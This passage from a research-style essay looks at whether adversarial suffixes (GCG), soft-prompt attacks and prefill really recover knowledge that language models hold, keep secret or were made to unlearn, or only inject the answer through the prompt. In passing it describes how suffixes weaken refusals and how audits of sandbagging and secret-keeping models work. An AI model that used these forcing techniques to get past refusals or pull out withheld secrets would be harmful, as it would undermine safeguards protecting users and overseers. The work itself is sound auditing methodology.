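| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

GCG suffixes worked on every model except GPT-4o, but the template did much better on those models. Both failed on GPT-4o. The comparison is unfair to GCG on most rows. According to the main text, the researchers ran the search on Llama-3 8B and reused the suffixes on the other models, although the model given in an appendix is different. If the main text is right, only the first row shows what GCG can do with access to the target's weights. The secrets were in the prompt, so the results provide little evidence about secrets in the weights.

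Running GCG on the secret-word model might not reveal much. GCG usually searches for a suffix that makes the model begin with the kind of affirmative opening that prefill supplies, and prefill led to a correct guess only 4.3% of the time. A suffix might still help, since Ben-Tov and colleagues found that suffixes weaken refusal even when the opening is already in place. Nobody appears to have tested this on a model trained to keep a secret.

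*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) argues that a model can't hide how it works from a search that uses gradients, because gradients shaped the model during training. The search optimises a *soft prompt*, a set of embeddings that it adjusts freely and never converts into real tokens. The argument is most convincing for sandbagging, because the auditor has the test's correct answers. The search can train on some questions, and the auditor can then check whether the prompt improves performance on others. An auditor looking for an unknown secret word has no correct answers to use for training or checking.

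Access also limits what an auditor can try. Outside auditors generally had black-box access in 2025, and Cywiński and colleagues cite evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3 as examples. Adversarial prompts and few-shot examples work in an ordinary chat window, but user-turn sampling and plain-text completion require control over the chat markers. Recent Claude models also don't support prefill. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and GCG all need the weights, so outsiders can use them freely only on open models such as DeepSeek-R1.

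## When does a recovered answer show that the model knew it?

An auditor who already has the correct answers can use them as targets, but the search may then write those answers into the prompt. Suppose the auditor uses GCG to find a suffix that makes a model say "Canberra". At each step, GCG keeps the candidate that makes "Canberra" most likely. One candidate might do this by weakening a refusal and another by spelling out fragments of the name, and the loss doesn't distinguish between them.

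The search has recovered an answer if the suffix weakens a refusal and the model then answers from its weights. If the suffix instead spells out the name, the answer comes from the prompt, which is *injection*. We can tell the two apart by asking whether the same search would also have produced "Canberra" from a model that never learned the answer.

An attack can inject the answer into a prompt without using gradients. In *REBEL* (2026), an attacker without access to the weights rewrites questions for an unlearned model and scores each reply by how much of the hidden answer it reveals. Choosing the best of eight rewrites by such a score can pass up to three bits about the answer into the next round. Ten rounds could pass 30 bits, enough in principle to pick out one item from a billion, although rewriting in ordinary language is unlikely to be that efficient. A model can repeat an answer that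 the prompt contains, so *REBEL*'s assumption that no prompt should reliably produce a truly unlearned fact can't hold for every prompt.

### How much can a prompt carry?

A prompt with $n$ freely chosen tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ can carry at most

$$C = n\log_2 V$$

bits. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, that is about 299 bits. An answer of eight tokens needs at most 120, so the suffix has room for it more than twice over. Many answers need far less. Picking out one of 1,000 towns takes about 10 bits, which is less than a single token can carry.

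Forcing a model to output a chosen string, as Zou and colleagues did in their exact-string test, is weak evidence that the model had stored that string.

The 299 bits are an upper limit, and real searches use only some of them. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) measured how many input tokens it takes to force random output tokens from a model with 70 million parameters. The search went through the positions in order and tried every vocabulary token at each one. It needed about eight input tokens for each output token, so 20 input tokens would force only two or three output tokens. GCG did much better in Zou and colleagues' test, but GCG can revisit earlier positions, the models in that test were larger, and the targets were ordinary language that a model can partly predict.

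Very short answers are easy to force. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) found that prompts of up to ten tokens could make a model produce the actual next token of a Wikipedia passage more than 97% of the time. Prompts of four or fewer tokens could make some of the least likely next tokens the most likely.

### Prompts that learn from other facts

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that testing AutoPrompt's prompts on facts that the search never used doesn't rule out injection. They trained two simple programs on AutoPrompt's training facts, without any language model. One always gave the most common answer for a relation and got 17.3% of the LAMA test right. The other also used the words in the subject's name and got 24.6%. It learned, for example, that an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet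 Impala.

To test whether prompts exploit such patterns, the researchers searched for prompts on a copy of BERT with random weights, which held no facts. They tried AutoPrompt and their own method, OptiPrompt, which optimises free vectors instead of real tokens. OptiPrompt scored 19.9% on the random model and 50.8% on the trained one. AutoPrompt scored 0.0% and 44.6%.

AutoPrompt's score of zero on a random model doesn't rule out that its prompts supply the answers, because a random model is also much harder to steer. When the researchers randomised only BERT's embeddings, AutoPrompt's prompts got 57.5% of the continents right by making the model produce "Antarctica", the most common answer. On the trained BERT, its prompts led the model to give the most common answer more than 95% of the time for six relations. With the prompt for "position held", BERT answered "bishop" for every person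 in the test, even though AutoPrompt bars answer words from its prompts.

One of AutoPrompt's largest gains was on musicians' genres, where its score rose from under 1% to about 55%. But BERT nearly always answered "jazz" when given the prompt, and that was correct for about 55% of the musicians, so the score is almost no evidence that BERT knew which genre each musician played.

Zhong and colleagues then divided the LAMA facts into an easy group, which at least one program could predict from the training facts alone, and a hard group containing the rest. The programs they tried included versions of BERT with random weights or embeddings, fine-tuned on the training facts. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over relations.

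| Facts | Hand-written | Jiang and colleagues | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 41.5 | 47.0 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| Hard | 24.3 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 33.0 |
| All | 31.1 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt beat the hand-written prompts by 26.7 points on the easy facts and by only 2.4 on the hard ones. The small gain on the hard facts is a better indication of how much the search improved recall, though some of the easy answers may also come from BERT's own knowledge, since a fact can be both stored and guessable. OptiPrompt's lead of 8.7 points is more convincing, although Zhong and colleagues warn that some of the hard facts may be predictable in ways their programs missed.

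### Optimised vectors can force almost anything

A freely adjusted embedding can carry far more information than a real token. In the smallest Pythia model Fort tested, a token's embedding consists of 512 16-bit numbers, or 8,192 bits, whereas the choice of a token carries about 16 bits. By adjusting a single embedding, Fort could make that model output about 24 random tokens, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters output about 128.

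In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) added optimised vectors to questions about TOFU's invented authors and counted how many vectors it took to make a model give the reference answer. Whenever a search failed, they doubled the number of vectors, up to 16. The table shows the average number needed.

| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
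|---|---|---|
| Never fine-tuned on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Fine-tuned on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned, seven methods | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

The attack extracted the biographies about as easily from a model that had never been trained on them as from one that had, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Its success on an unlearned model therefore doesn't show whether any knowledge of the biographies remained after unlearning. With more optimisation steps, one or two vectors were enough to extract every answer.

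The researchers also tried strings of random characters, which no model could have memorised. One vector could make the model output 150 of these characters, and ten vectors could make it output more than 400, though some searches needed several restarts.

These results don't carry over directly to GCG, which must use real tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest that GCG's weakness may make it more suitable for auditing. They also doubt whether the usual affirmative opening is enough to recover a specific unlearned passage.

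### Can a long prefix of real tokens do the same?

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that even a prompt made of real tokens could inject the answers into a model. They examined an attack by Łucki and colleagues, who used a version of GCG to find a 100-token prefix for an unlearned model. With the prefix, the model correctly answered nearly 55% of about 1,300 biology questions from WMDP. Feng and colleagues estimate that encoding those answers takes $1300 \times 2 \times 0.55 \approx 1430$ bits, since each question has four options and so takes two bits. The prefix can hold about 1,500 bits. Fewer bits would actually be needed, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right.

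The prefix had room for the answers, but it didn't necessarily contain them. Łucki and colleagues optimised it on fewer than ten examples, so they never used most of the answers as targets.

Feng and colleagues tried to show that injection happens in practice. They trained a copy of a small Llama model on the test questions until it overfitted, then used seven questions to optimise a prefix on that copy. When they gave the prefix to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the prefix injected knowledge. But the original model already knew some biology, and the prefix may just have made it better at answering multiple-choice questions. Optimising a second prefix on the original model with the same seven questions would have helped distinguish between the two explanations.

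### What each control excludes

A control model, trained similarly but without the content, addresses the injection objection most directly. Giving it the same suffix is a useful start, but the result can mislead because GCG suffixes often fail on other models. The researcher should also run a new search on the control with the same target and the same amount of compute. If that search succeeds just as often, success on the original model is no evidence of stored knowledge. The control must also be able to use hints, which the randomly initialised BERT could not do.

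Invented facts make it much easier to find a control, since a model can't have learned about people who appear in no text. This no longer holds once the facts are published, and Chen and colleagues note that nobody can guarantee that models released after TOFU weren't trained on it. Models can also sometimes guess invented facts. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU, on some multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, and its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly. They attribute the increase to patterns in the dataset.

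False targets show how much the search can force by itself. The researcher runs the search once with the true answer, "Canberra", as the target and again with wrong answers of the same length in tokens. If the search reaches "Sydney" in as few steps and with as low a loss, its success with "Canberra" shows only that the search is powerful. The false answers should be about as plausible as the true one, which the researcher can check by comparing their probabilities on a control model. Otherwise the true answer may be easier to force only because it is a more common word.

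Testing a suffix on new facts ensures that it doesn't contain their answers, as long as nobody used those answers to choose it. The results from Zhong and colleagues show that correct answers could still come from repeating a common answer or from clues in names. A test in which every answer is different removes the benefit of repeating a common one.

A target that contains only the opening of the reply, such as "The town is", keeps the answer out of the search. The answer can still influence the result if the researcher tries 50 suffixes and keeps the one that gives the right town. The model may also guess the town, so this control works best together with a control model.

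Limiting the prompt's length, as in the adversarial compression ratio, helps show that the model knew a long passage. It does little for short facts, because even one token can pick out any of 32,000 towns. Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add, but acknowledge that their measures of it are rough.

### A worked example

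Suppose a developer teaches a model the home towns of 100 invented beekeepers, each from a different town, and then makes it forget them. A control model has had the same training without the beekeepers. A researcher uses 50 of the beekeepers to find suffixes, searching separately for each model with the same settings, and keeps the other 50 for testing. The counts below are invented and show how many times out of 50 the model named the town in question.

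| Test | Unlearned model | Control model |
|---|---|---|
| Test beekeepers, plain question | 4 | 3 |
| Search beekeepers, one suffix each, true town as target | 46 | 44 |
| Search beekeepers, one suffix each, false town as target | 43 | 44 |
| Test beekeepers, one shared suffix, opening as target | 27 | 5 |

The 46 successes are no evidence that the unlearned model still holds the facts, because the search forced the true towns from the control almost as often, and it forced false towns almost as often as true ones. Without these comparisons, the successes would look like a 92% recovery rate.

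The shared suffix gives much better evidence, even though it succeeded less often. The search didn't use the test beekeepers' towns, and the control named only five of them. If $h$ is the number of right answers, $N$ the number of questions and $g$ the control's success rate, an estimate of how many facts the suffix recovered is

$$k = \frac{h-gN}{1-g}$$

With $h = 27$, $N = 50$ and $g = 0.1$, this gives $22/0.9$, or about 24, so about three of the 27 right answers were probably lucky guesses. The formula assumes that the unlearned model guesses as well as the control does, and it doesn't identify which answers were guesses. If the control had named 25 towns instead of five, the 27 right answers would be very weak evidence that the unlearned model knew the towns.

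### Failure to elicit is not absence

The suffix in the example did not recover about 26 towns. The model may no longer store them, or the suffix may not have worked on those questions.

Showing that a model lacks a fact is harder than showing that it has one. Under the definitions used by Calderon and colleagues, one suitable context is enough to show that a model has encoded a fact, but showing that it hasn't would require ruling out every context, and no search can try them all. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) found that models hold more knowledge than the best single prompt template reveals, and that training models to follow instructions made them worse at recalling facts.

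More freedom in the search doesn't guarantee better recall either. Like AutoPrompt, OptiPrompt did worse than the hand-written sentences on capital cities, with its best version scoring 60.7% to their 68.0%.

Measured accuracy also depends on the answer format. In Feng and colleagues' tests with a GCG prefix, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions was 53.9% when they scored the most likely option letter, but 26.3% when the model had to write the answer. Part of this gap arises because a letter is easier to guess. Feng and colleagues recommend testing several formats. They also recommend memorisation tests, in which a positive result strongly suggests that the information is present but a negative one is inconclusive.

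A failed search is more informative if the same method usually works on facts that a model certainly holds and withholds. Let $r$ be its success rate on such facts and $f$ its success rate on a control model. The odds that the model holds a fact then change by these factors:

$$\text{after a success: } \frac{r}{f},\qquad \text{after a failure: } \frac{1-r}{1-f}$$

Suppose $r$ is 0.6, $f$ is 0.1, and the researcher starts with even odds. A success multiplies the odds by 6 and raises the probability from 50% to about 86%. A failure multiplies them by about 0.44 and lowers the probability only to about 31%. In the beekeeper example, the search that targeted the true town has an $f$ of 0.88, so even if $r$ were 1, a success would multiply the odds by only about 1.14.

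Researchers can estimate $r$ using models with planted secrets, such as the password-locked models that Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built. But a method that works on a planted secret may work less well on a fact that a model withholds for other reasons, so the estimate may be too high.

### Does the source of the answer always matter?

Some outputs are harmful whatever their source. If a chatbot gives out someone's home address, that person is exposed whether the model memorised the address or worked it out from other details. A company may also want its chatbot never to produce a certain insult, even if a user had to supply most of the words. Chen and colleagues accept this point and consider soft-token attacks useful for testing models against powerful attackers, but not for checking what a model has forgotten.

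The argument is weaker when the harm comes from learning something new. An attacker who needs the full answer as a target already has it, and so learns nothing by forcing the model to repeat it. Partial knowledge is more worrying because, as Chen and colleagues point out, someone who roughly knows the removed information might use part of the answer as a target and get the model to supply the rest. An attack that targets only an affirmative opening requires even less knowledge of the answer, so it can be dangerous without proving that the model stored the answer.

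Deletion and copyright claims often concern what the model itself contains, so the source of a recovered answer matters for them. A regulator who took Chen and colleagues' soft-token results at face value would wrongly conclude that Llama 2 had retained information about authors who never appeared in its training data.
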